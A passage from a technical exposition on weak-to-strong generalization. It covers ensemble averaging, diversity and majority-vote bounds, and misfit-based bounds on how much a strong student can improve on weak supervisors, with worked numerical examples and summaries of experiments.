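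The arithmetic mean limits the damage from a single confident mistake. If one supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.0001, the arithmetic mean is 0.35 and the normalised geometric mean only 0.015. With $m$ supervisors, the arithmetic mean is at least $1/m$ times the highest probability that any of them gave to the right answer, so its cross-entropy exceeds the best supervisor's by at most $\ln m$ on any input. The geometric mean has no such limit, and it breaks down when supervisors give bare answers instead of probabilities, because the log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

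Student training often uses the arithmetic mean by default. Cross-entropy is linear in the label being imitated, so training a student on every supervisor's labels separately has the same average loss, up to a constant factor, as training it on their arithmetic mean. Using the geometric mean requires combining the labels before training. Heskes's analysis explains why there are two averages. Under KL divergence, the arithmetic mean is the centre of a set of targets, and the geometric mean is the centre of a set of predictions. Weak labels play both roles, as predictions when scored against the truth and as targets when used to train a student.

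### Why votes are different

Counting errors means using a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The vote is the centroid for this loss because the most popular answer is the one that the fewest supervisors reject. But the decomposition still fails, because Wood and colleagues' Theorem 10 shows that, for any combination rule, the difference between the supervisors' average error and the combined error must depend on the correct answer.

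A single question is enough to prove that no measure computed from the supervisors' answers alone can equal the gain. Suppose 60% of supervisors answer yes and 40% answer no. The average error is 0.4 if yes is right and 0.6 if no is right. A rule that outputs yes gains 0.4 in the first case and loses 0.4 in the second. A rule that outputs no loses 0.6 in the first and gains 0.6 in the second. The gain from either output depends on which answer is right, but a measure computed from the answers alone has the same value in both cases. Heskes proves more broadly that Bregman divergences, and versions of them under a change of variables, are the only losses with a clean split of this kind, which rules out both counted errors and absolute error.

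Three voters on three yes-or-no items show how badly disagreement can mislead:

| | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Item 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Item 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Three voters answer three yes-or-no questions, and each says no to a different one, so the majority vote is always yes. If the right answer is always yes, voting lowers the error rate from each voter's 1/3 to 0, but if the right answer is always no, voting raises it from 2/3 to 1. Every pair of voters disagrees on two of the three questions in both cases, because the voters' answers don't change.

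Even measures that use the right answers can be the same in both cases. The correlation between two voters' errors, for example, is −0.5 in each. The previous section's result for squared error still holds for these ballots. The share of yes votes is 2/3 on every item, and its squared error is 2/9 lower than the average voter's whichever answer is right. Majority voting rounds that share up to a yes, which changes the squared error from 1/9 to 0 if yes is right and from 4/9 to 1 if no is right.

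For two-option questions, Wood and colleagues relate their analysis to an earlier distinction by Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva between good and bad diversity. Diversity is good when the majority is right, because the vote overrides the dissenters' mistakes, and bad when the majority is wrong, because the dissenters' correct answers are discarded. The vote's error rate equals the voters' average error rate, minus the average share of dissenters on items the majority gets right, plus their average share on items it gets wrong, with both averages taken over all items.

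### What accuracy adds

Some guarantees for majority votes exist, but they all require information about accuracy. A vote between two options can be wrong only if at least half the voters are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the average voter's. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that contrived examples reach this limit. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) rules out such examples with a condition called *competence*. Roughly, close votes must be right at least as often as they are wrong, whatever margin counts as close. A competent panel's vote is at least as accurate as its average member, though it can be less accurate than its best member.

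Another bound, the C-bound, combines the average error rate $r$ with the average disagreement rate $d$ between two voters:

$$\text{vote error} \le 1 - \frac{(1-2r)^2}{1-2d}, \qquad r < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At a fixed average error, more disagreement lowers this bound. In the three-voter example, if the right answer is "yes", $r$ is 1/3, $d$ is 4/9 (counting each voter's zero disagreement with itself), and the bound is zero. If the right answer is "no", $r$ is 2/3 and the bound does not apply. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) shows that the C-bound is tighter than twice the average error only when $d$ is larger than $r$. Correlated supervisors may not disagree that much. In a large panel with error rates of 0.3 and an error correlation of 0.4, roughly the figures for Kohli's judges, two voters would disagree on only about 25% of two-option items. The C-bound would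 then be 0.68, which is worse than the 0.6 given by doubling the average error.

Accuracy also complicates the evidence from real models. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 trios from 30 language models and tested them on 356 multiple-choice exam questions. Every trio could in principle have beaten its best member, which always missed some questions that another member got right. But the majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of trios. The figure rose to 18.7% when Kim chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. This comparison is fairer because nobody knows the best member in advance.

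Trios that disagreed more gained less over their best member, with a rank correlation of −0.67. This does not mean that disagreement was harmful, because weaker models disagree more, and the accuracy of a trio's members accounted for 92% of the variation in its disagreement. When Kim adjusted for the members' mean accuracy and the best member's accuracy, the correlation became positive, at 0.29, although it depended on which models were in the pool. Shared errors had a more consistent relationship with gain. Trios whose members were more often wrong on the same question gained less under every adjustment Kim tried, although the strength of the relationship varied widely.

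A simple identity explains why one has to hold accuracy fixed. For any two supervisors,

$$\text{average error} = \text{both wrong} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{exactly one wrong}).$$

If the supervisors' average error stays the same, every two percentage points of extra disagreement about which questions they get right reduce their shared error by one point. If the average error rises, disagreement can increase without any fall in shared error.

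### Trading diversity against bias and variance

Wood and colleagues extend the decomposition to models that could have turned out differently with other training data. Bias and variance here refer to repeated training, not to a supervisor's errors across inputs. A model's bias is the loss of its central prediction, the centroid over training runs, and its variance is the average divergence of individual runs from that centre. Apart from noise in the true labels,

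$$\text{expected loss} = \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity},$$

where diversity is the expected value of the disagreement term above. For models of the same kind, diversity cannot exceed the average variance. Combining them can remove the scatter between training runs but not a mistake that every run tends to make. Models of different kinds can have different central predictions, and combining those also makes the ensemble's bias lower than the average member's.

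In *bagging*, each member trains on its own random resample of the data. When Wood and colleagues bagged decision trees to predict house prices, the average bias and variance stayed constant as they added trees, so the whole improvement came from diversity. With 30 trees of unlimited depth, the squared error was 0.30. This was close to the average bias of 0.28, so more trees of the same kind could reduce the error very little.

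Diversity was a less reliable guide to error when the models themselves changed. In the digit-recognition experiment described earlier, the larger networks (100 hidden units against 20) performed better despite their lower diversity because their average bias and variance were much lower. Within each size, diversity closely tracked the reduction in classification error as the ensemble grew, with squared correlations of 0.998 for the small networks and 0.992 for the large ones. In another test, with ten trees in every ensemble and only their depth varying, the squared correlation fell to about 0.59 because deeper trees also had different bias and variance.

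The best balance between members' accuracy and their diversity can depend on the number of members. A random forest adds extra randomness to bagged trees, which raises both their variance and their diversity. On the digits, the forest did worse than ordinary bagging with few trees and better with many, because the less accurate trees helped only when there were enough of them for their mistakes to cancel.

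Wood and colleagues conclude that diversity should be managed alongside bias and variance instead of maximised. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that, as with squared error, attempts to increase diversity often change the other terms too. This warning applies especially to large networks. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of neural-network classifiers and found that encouraging diversity often hurt the high-capacity ones, while discouraging it was often harmless. When every member already gives the right answer with near certainty, making them disagree requires making some of them worse. Even methods that kept the members' accuracy intact, such as mixing architectures, gave up gains available from using stronger members, so Abe suggests choosing stronger members even if they are less diverse.

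## How a student's misfit with weak labels bounds its gain

Averaging removes some of the supervisors' error before training starts. The student can remove more by not fully reproducing the weak labels it is trained on. Its misfit is here the mean squared difference between its predictions and those labels. Under three assumptions, the student's squared error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit. Misfit, like ambiguity, can be computed without knowing the target.

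### The misfit bound

Take one supervisor with label $g = f + e$, which could itself be the average of a panel, and write $s$ for the trained student, the function in the student class $\mathcal{S}$ that is closest to the labels:

$$s = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}[(h(x) - g(x))^2].$$

Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]}_{\text{student's error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2]}_{\text{supervisor's error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2]}_{\text{misfit}}.$$

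The theorem assumes that the student class is convex and contains the target (realizability). It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum over the whole population of inputs, as if the student had unlimited weakly labelled data. It assumes nothing about the supervisor, whose errors can be biased or systematic.

In the four-essay example, the student's misfit with the averaged labels is 0.5, which is exactly its gain over them.

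A student's squared error cannot be negative, so under these assumptions the supervisor's squared error is at least the misfit. A large misfit is therefore enough to identify a bad supervisor without clean labels. The supervisor may still be bad when the misfit is small, because the student may have copied its errors.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarizes the theorem as saying that a larger misfit means a larger improvement. A larger misfit does guarantee a larger gain, but it does not necessarily make the student more accurate. A supervisor with an error of 6 and a misfit of 4 guarantees a student error of at most 2, while one with an error of 3 and a misfit of 2 guarantees at most 1. The same caution applies to two ideas that Charikar and colleagues leave for later work: looking for supervisors with large misfits,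 and combining several supervisors in the hope of a gain close to the sum of their misfits.

### The proof

If we picture each function as a point, the student class is a region, and the weak labels are a point that may lie outside it. Training finds the point in the region nearest to the weak labels, an operation called *projection*.

Start by splitting the supervisor's error at the student, $g - f = (g - s) + (s - f)$. Squaring and averaging gives

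$$\mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-f)].$$

This is true of any three functions. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative.

To show that, move the student a fraction $t$ of the way towards the target, to $h_t = s + t(f - s)$. Realizability puts $f$ in the student class, and convexity then puts every $h_t$ with $t$ between 0 and 1 in the class too. Exact minimisation means that no function in the class is closer to the labels than $s$, so $\mathbb{E}[(h_t - g)^2] \ge \mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2]$. Expanding the left side and cancelling the common term leaves

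$$2t\,\mathbb{E}[(s-g)(f-s)] + t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2] \ge 0.$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero removes the second term, so $\mathbb{E}[(s-g)(f-s)]$ is at least zero. Reversing the sign of both factors gives $\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-f)]$, the average in the last term of the first equation, which completes the proof.

Geometrically, the student, the labels and the target form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the labels to the target is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. Elad Hazan credits this fact about projections to "Pythagoras, circa 500 BC" and states it as a theorem in his textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019).

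Without convexity, the student can do worse than its supervisor, even on a single essay. Suppose the student can only answer 0 or 3, the target is 0 and the weak label is 2. The student answers 3 because it is closer to the label, so its squared error is 9, compared with the supervisor's 4. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) assumes neither convexity nor realizability, but its bound has an extra term.

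Inexact training can break the bound too. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves every label, a crude version of the shrinkage that regularisation causes. If the target is 1 and the supervisor correctly answers 1, the student answers 0.5. The misfit is 0.25, but the student's error is 0.25 higher than the supervisor's, not lower. If the supervisor wrongly answers 2, the same student answers 1, which is correct. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to other losses and proves that the bound still holds to within any chosen tolerance if training gets close enough to the minimum.

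The gain can also be much larger than the misfit. For example, if the target is 3, the weak label is 8, and the student can give any score from 0 to 5, the student answers 5, the closest it can get to the label. Its squared error is 4 and the supervisor's is 25, so the gain is 21, but the misfit is only 9.

### An imperfect class and finite data

Real student classes rarely contain the target exactly, and students learn from a limited number of labels. Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2 allows for both. Let $A$ be the squared error of the best function in the student class, so that $A = 0$ under realizability, and let $n$ be the number of weakly labelled examples. If all the functions involved are bounded, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

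$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + O(\sqrt{A}) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the student class. The misfit here is the misfit on the whole population, which one would estimate on fresh inputs. A student flexible enough to reproduce all its training labels can have no misfit on those and still disagree with the supervisor elsewhere.

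The term in $A$ arises because the proof applies Theorem 1 to the best function in the class and then converts the result into distances from the target. The conversion adds distances rather than squared distances, so the squared error can grow by more than $A$. If the student is 1 away from the best function and the best function is 0.1 away from the target, the student can be 1.1 away from the target. Its squared error is then 1.21 instead of 1, although $A$ is only 0.01.

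The fourth roots come from taking a square root twice. With $n$ examples, the fitted student's misfit exceeds the smallest possible misfit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. By the projection argument, the squared distance between the fitted student and the ideal one is at most this excess. Converting that squared distance into a change in error requires a second square root, so halving the resulting term requires 16 times as many examples.

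The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it gives no numerical guarantee for a particular student. If $A$ is not small, the $\sqrt{A}$ term can exceed the misfit, and the bound then allows the student to be worse than its supervisor.

A limited sample can be a source of gain, although it enters Theorem 2 only as a disadvantage. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), supervisor and student both fit unregularised linear regressions over the same class of functions, so with unlimited labels the student would copy its supervisor. The paper finds the student's advantage at an intermediate number of weak labels, and cites large experiments with language models in which adding more weakly labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain.

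### Transmitted and filtered error

For a linear student class, such as all linear functions of fixed features, the inequality in Theorem 1 becomes an equality. The class extends in both directions from the student, so $t$ in the proof can also be negative, which moves the student away from the target. Taking $t$ negative shows that $\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-f)]$ is at most zero, and the positive case already showed that it is at least zero. The expectation is therefore zero, so the angle at the student is a right angle and the gain equals the misfit.

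The same geometry identifies which errors the student copies. Any error splits into a part that belongs to the student class and a part that is orthogonal to every function in the class, $e = e_\parallel + e_\perp$. The student can represent $e_\parallel$, the *transmitted error*, and copies it. It cannot represent any of $e_\perp$, the *filtered error*, and drops it. If the target is in the class, training on $f + e$ therefore produces $s = f + e_\parallel$, and

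$$\text{supervisor's error} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e_\parallel^2]}_{\text{student's error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e_\perp^2]}_{\text{misfit = gain}}.$$

Suppose a student scores three essays by length alone, and its scores for the short, medium and long essays must lie on a straight line. The correct scores are 4, 5 and 6, which lie on a line, but the supervisor scores the medium essay three points too high.

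| | Short | Medium | Long | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Supervisor's label | 4 | 8 | 6 | |
| Student | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Supervisor's error | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Transmitted error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered error | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The line closest to 4, 8 and 6 passes through 5, 6 and 7. Because the student fits a line, it cannot reproduce the bump in the middle, but it copies the supervisor's average error of one point. The squared error falls from 3 to 1, and this gain of 2 equals the misfit. A student trained on true labels would make no errors here, so the PGR in squared error is 2/3, which is the share of the supervisor's squared error that the student removes.

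The student now scores the short and the long essay wrongly, though the supervisor had scored both correctly. Charikar and colleagues remark that any misfit is in the correct direction under realizability, but this is true only of the squared error averaged over all inputs.

Their theorem does not specify which errors a supervisor is likely to make. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace those errors to the supervisor's features. Even a supervisor trained on true labels makes errors if its features miss part of the target. A student whose features cover the missing part could learn it from true labels, but a student trained on the weak labels reproduces the omission. The student comes closer to what it would have learned from true labels when its main features cover less of what the supervisor's features miss. Xue and colleagues measured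 this overlap without using task labels in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models on eight datasets, and found that it correlated strongly with the students' performance.

They also show that a student can fit every mistake in its training labels and still not repeat the ones that don't align with its main features when it is tested on new inputs.

### Gain and misfit in synthetic networks

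Charikar and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial tasks with a known target. The target was a random linear function of 16 features, which a random five-layer neural network computed from eight inputs. The supervisor had two layers and the student eight. Both learned their features from ten practice tasks with 2,000 examples each.

The researchers then froze the features and drew 100 new tasks. For each task, they fitted the supervisor's final linear layer to 2,000 true labels, had the supervisor label 2,000 new inputs, and fitted the student's final layer to those labels. They used another 2,000 inputs to estimate the two errors and the misfit.

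The experiment had three versions. In the first, the student had the target's own features, so realizability held exactly. In the second, both models used the features they had learned. In the third, both models had noisy copies of the target's features, with five times as much noise in the supervisor's. In all three, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. Theorem 1 guarantees only that the gain is at least the misfit, but every student class here was linear, so the geometry predicts equality when the student's features are good.

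### When the class misses part of the target

If the labels 4, 8 and 6 from the essay example are instead correct, the supervisor's squared error is 0. The student still answers 5, 6 and 7, so the misfit is still 2, but the student's squared error is now 2 and the gain is −2. The labels and the student's answers are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

Li and Cai derive the exact gain for a linear class that need not contain the target. Split the target in the same way as the error, into a part $f_\parallel$ in the class and an orthogonal part $f_\perp$. The best function in the class is $f_\parallel$, and its squared error is $A = \mathbb{E}[f_\perp^2]$. The student learns $f_\parallel + e_\parallel$, so it is wrong by $e_\parallel - f_\perp$. These two parts are orthogonal, and therefore

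$$\text{student's error} = \mathbb{E}[e_\parallel^2] + A, \qquad \text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[e_\perp^2] - A.$$

The student improves on its supervisor only if it filters out more error than its own limitations add. A perfect supervisor leaves no error to filter, so the student loses $A$. (Xue and colleagues derive an approximate version of the first equation for students trained on finite data with little regularisation.)

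The supervisors' accuracy alone does not determine whether the student gains. In Li and Cai's numerical example, the supervisors' squared errors average 5, of which 4 lies in one direction and 1 in another, and $A$ is 2. If the student filters out the large component, its average error is 3 and it gains 2. If it copies the large component and filters out the small one, its average error is 6 and it loses 1. In both cases, a student trained on true labels would have an error of 2.

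The misfit goes wrong here because it counts everything the student fails to reproduce, whether that is the supervisor's error or a correct part of the target. It equals $\mathbb{E}[(f_\perp + e_\perp)^2]$, and expanding the square gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2A - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f_\perp e_\perp].$$

If the filtered error is orthogonal to the missing part of the target, the misfit exceeds the gain by $2A$. If the supervisor misses the same part of the target as the student, then $e_\perp = -f_\perp$, so the last two terms cancel and the misfit equals the gain.

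Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles in their synthetic experiments to produce this failure, with the eight-layer network labelling data for the two-layer one. The supervisor's labels were almost perfect, but the student could not represent them. The misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy, and the plots were mirror images of the earlier ones. This follows from the formula, because with $e$ close to zero the misfit is $A$ and the gain is $-A$.

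Charikar and colleagues got the same reversal without swapping the networks when they cut the data for learning features to five practice tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, and it then lost accuracy as a student. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features, not its size.

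### Molecules, essays and reviews

They also tested the bound on three datasets for predicting a physical property of molecules: solubility in water (ESOL), the energy released or absorbed on dissolving (FreeSolv), and how readily the molecule dissolves in fat (Lipop). The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer trained for 100 epochs, or passes, on a large collection of molecules. The supervisors were eight two-layer transformers trained for two epochs. Their hidden size, the number of values a model uses to represent each piece of input, ranged from 8 to 96, compared with 768 for MolBERT. For the prediction task, they trained only a linear layer on top of each model.

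Charikar and colleagues report that the misfit accurately characterised the gain on all three datasets. They found largely the same trend when models scored English learners' essays on six criteria or rated French reviews of public services.

The bound also suggests a way to choose among several supervisors. Train one student on each, subtract each student's misfit from its supervisor's error, and keep the student with the smallest difference. For Lipop, the averages over three splits of the data were:

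| Supervisor's hidden size | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's true error | Excess over the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The most accurate student has the smallest difference, and the students fall in nearly the same order in both columns (rank correlation 0.93). But every student's true error exceeds the bound in Theorem 1 by 0.04 to 0.17, so the misfit overstated the gain for all eight supervisors. The excess is generally larger for the bigger supervisors. This may be because they capture parts of the target that the student's features miss. The student would then drop correct information, which adds to the misfit even though it isn't a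 gain. Finite training data could also be responsible.

The other two datasets fit the theory less well. On ESOL the rule again identifies the best student, but the supervisor's error minus the misfit is negative for four of the eight supervisors. A squared error can't be negative, so Theorem 1's assumptions fail there, and Charikar and colleagues accept that the error terms are not negligible. The students' true errors exceeded the bound by 1.1 to 3.4, which are large gaps given that the best student's error was only 1.39. On FreeSolv the rule selects the student trained by the supervisor with hidden size 32. That student ranked fourth with an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84.

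The simpler rule of always using the largest supervisor does at least as well. It gives the same choice on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78, although errors on FreeSolv varied widely between splits. These tables are therefore weak evidence for choosing supervisors by misfit.

The rule also requires each supervisor's true error, which can only be measured with clean labels. Anyone with enough clean labels to do this could test the eight students directly instead. The rule saves effort only when the supervisors' errors are already known, for example from earlier tests on the same kind of input.

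## Misfit bounds for cross-entropy and for non-convex student classes

The misfit bound of the previous section requires squared error and a convex student class. Language-model classifiers usually meet neither condition, because developers train them on cross-entropy and even a logistic layer on frozen features gives a non-convex class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the bound to cross-entropy, but only for students that minimise a reversed version of the usual training loss. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Gengze Xu, Wei Yao and colleagues drop the convexity and realizability assumptions. Their inequality holds for any supervisor and student, but it contains a leftover term that can cancel the guaranteed gain.

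### Which argument the student occupies

A Bregman divergence changes when its two arguments swap places, so a bound has to specify where the student goes. Suppose the student class is convex and contains the target, and training finds the function $s$ in the class that minimises $\mathbb{E}[B_\phi(s,g)]$. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[B_\phi(f,s)] \le \mathbb{E}[B_\phi(f,g)] - \mathbb{E}[B_\phi(s,g)].$$

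Setting $\phi(g) = g^2$ gives the bound for squared error. For classification, the divergence is KL. Cross-entropy differs from KL only by the target's entropy, which adds the same constant to both errors, so the inequality also holds for cross-entropy.

The student comes second in its own error and first in the misfit. To see why, expand the supervisor's error:

$$B_\phi(f,g) = B_\phi(f,s) + B_\phi(s,g) + (f-s)\big(\phi'(s) - \phi'(g)\big).$$

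This holds for any three numbers, and the theorem follows if the last term is not negative on average. As $s$ changes, $B_\phi(s,g)$ changes at the rate $\phi'(s) - \phi'(g)$, so the last term is the rate at which the misfit changes when the student starts to move towards the target. If the student minimises the misfit over a convex class containing the target, moving towards the target cannot lower the misfit, so the rate cannot be negative. The projection proof for squared error uses the same step.

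If training minimises $B_\phi(g,s)$, with the student as the second argument, the rate is instead $\phi''(s)(s-g)$. The two rates are equal for squared error, so the order of the arguments didn't matter there, but they differ for KL, and the proof fails.

### Forward and reverse KL in training

Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence, $K(g,s)$, but the theorem requires the reverse KL divergence, $K(s,g)$. Forward KL weights each answer by the supervisor's probability, so it penalises a student most for assigning almost no probability to an answer to which the supervisor assigns high probability. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability, so it penalises a student most for assigning high probability to an answer to which the supervisor assigns almost none.

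Suppose two yes-or-no questions have identical features, so the student must give both the same probability of yes. The supervisor gives the two probabilities from the earlier averaging example, 0.7 for one and 0.97 for the other. Reverse KL leads the student to their normalised geometric mean and forward KL to their arithmetic mean:

| Training loss | Student's probability | Misfit in that loss | Gain if both answers are yes | Gain if both are no |
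|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.897 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Forward KL | 0.835 | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.553 |

The forward student gains less than its misfit when both answers are yes, even though the class here is convex and contains the target. When both answers are no, it gains far more than the reverse student. Reverse KL is therefore safer here but, like the geometric mean, not always more accurate.

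Forward training also has a guarantee if the class is convex in log odds, as it is for one logistic layer with unrestricted weights. A mirrored version of the proof then gives $\mathbb{E}[K(s,f)] \le \mathbb{E}[K(g,f)] - \mathbb{E}[K(g,s)]$. But this bounds the student's error with the arguments of $K$ reversed, and that error is infinite whenever the target is exactly 0 or 1 and the student's prediction is not, so the guarantee is useless for ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

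Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the reverse-KL bound and compared the losses on two datasets of preferences between replies, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Smaller GPT-2 models supervised larger ones with 4,000 labels. Reverse KL produced the more accurate student in all 12 combinations of models and dataset. Students trained with reverse KL or reverse cross-entropy matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of the 12.

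Yao and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that reverse KL concentrates on the supervisor's confident predictions, whereas forward KL also makes the student imitate the supervisor's unreliable low probabilities. This explanation is incomplete when the choice is between two replies, because a student flexible enough to match every label would do so under either loss. The losses can therefore differ only in how they trade off fit across inputs or in how training proceeds. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

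Reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL without the student's entropy term. This makes it linear in the student's probability, so a flexible student minimises it by outputting 0 or 1. Labels of 0.5005 and 0.99 therefore both push the student towards 1, though the first pushes more weakly. Xu and colleagues tested this by shrinking every label's distance from one half by a factor of 1,000. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy.

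With unshrunk labels, reverse cross-entropy beat the ordinary loss in all six model pairs on helpfulness but in only one of six on harmlessness. Two losses that combine both directions were best or tied for best in all 12 of these cases, though the reported figure for each is the best of four or five settings.

### Averages of k logistic heads

The reverse-KL theorem still assumes a convex student class, and the functions that a logistic layer can represent do not form one. If two logistic curves rise from 0 to 1 far enough apart, their average levels off near one half between the two rises, and no single logistic curve has that shape.

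Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student be a weighted average of $k$ logistic layers, or heads, on the same frozen features. If one of the heads could represent the target, and regularisation keeps the heads' probabilities away from zero, then a student that comes close enough to the smallest possible reverse KL satisfies

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + O\!\left(\sqrt{c/k}\right),$$

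where $c$ is the number of possible answers. The rate comes from a sampling argument. The ideal student is a weighted average of perhaps a huge number of heads. Draw $k$ of them at random, in proportion to their weights, and average those. The result is typically off by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, so at least one set of $k$ heads must be that good. Halving the error term takes four times as many heads.

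Adding heads makes the misfit a more reliable lower bound on the gain, but does not guarantee a larger gain. Each added head enlarges the class, so the smallest achievable misfit can only stay the same or fall.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiment as a classification task, with 100 heads and between 2 and 100 classes. The gain was close to the misfit throughout, though noisier with 100 classes. They then had GPT-2 supervise its three larger versions on four text datasets, training only the heads. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. The larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, which meant a larger gain because the supervisor's error was fixed within each comparison. Two image datasets with AlexNet as the supervisor showed the same pattern.

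On the real datasets, however, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the students fell short of the bound. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed much of this to a failure of realizability, because even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, gain and misfit matched much better. This supports the theorem, since the substitute target lies in the student class by construction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the student's error against the true answers.

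The difference between misfit and gain narrowed as $k$ increased from 1 to 100 on every dataset except ImageNet. ImageNet has $c = 1{,}000$ classes, so $c/k$ never fell below 10 there.

### Supervisors and students as random draws

Xu and colleagues avoid assumptions about the student class by averaging errors and misfit over all possible training runs of the supervisor and student, as well as over inputs. A supervisor trained on a different random sample would have given different labels, and the student would have been different too.

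For squared error, start from the expansion used in the projection proof, now averaged over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-f)].$$

Now hold the student fixed. Several different supervisors could have produced it, and $s - f$ is the same for all of them, so only $g$ varies in the last term. Replacing $g$ by its average over those supervisors leaves the term unchanged:

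$$\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-f)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] - s)(s-f)\big].$$

The function $\mathbb{E}[g \mid s]$ is the *posterior mean teacher*, the average of the supervisors that could have produced this student, each weighted by how probable it is given the student. If the student equals it, the leftover term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If not, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the damage:

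$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s - \mathbb{E}[g \mid s])^2]}.$$

Theorem 4.1 of Xu and colleagues is the same statement for every Bregman divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}[B_\phi(f,s)] \le \mathbb{E}[B_\phi(f,g)] - \mathbb{E}[B_\phi(s,g)] + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi'(s) - \mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)\mid s])^2\big]}.$$

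For KL, the leftover term is zero when the student's log odds equal the average log odds of the supervisors that could have produced it. A companion inequality swaps the arguments of every divergence, and its leftover term is zero when the student equals the ordinary posterior mean.

Suppose an essay deserves a score of 10, and the supervisor is equally likely to be one that gives it 8 or one that gives it 12. The supervisor's expected squared error is 4. Four possible students show what the inequality does:

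| Student's score after a label of 8 or 12 | Posterior mean teacher | Misfit | Largest leftover | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 12 | 8 or 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 or 11 | 8 or 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Always 0 | 10 | 104 | 200 | 100 | −96 |

The first student copies its supervisor, so its score reveals which one it had. It equals its posterior mean teacher but gains nothing. The third student gives the same score whichever supervisor it had, and gains 4. Its gain would still be 4 if the essay deserved a 13, because its squared error would be 9 and the supervisors' would average 13. This is the ambiguity decomposition again, applied to supervisors that might have been used instead of an existing panel, and the error the supervisors share again remains.

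When the condition holds, the gain is therefore the variance that remains among the supervisors consistent with a given student. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the second student differs from its posterior mean teacher and still gains 3, three times its misfit.

Removing the convexity and realizability assumptions weakens the bound, because the leftover may exceed the misfit, as it does in the second and fourth rows. The leftover also includes the student's own error, which nobody can measure without clean labels.

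### A larger student in ridge regression

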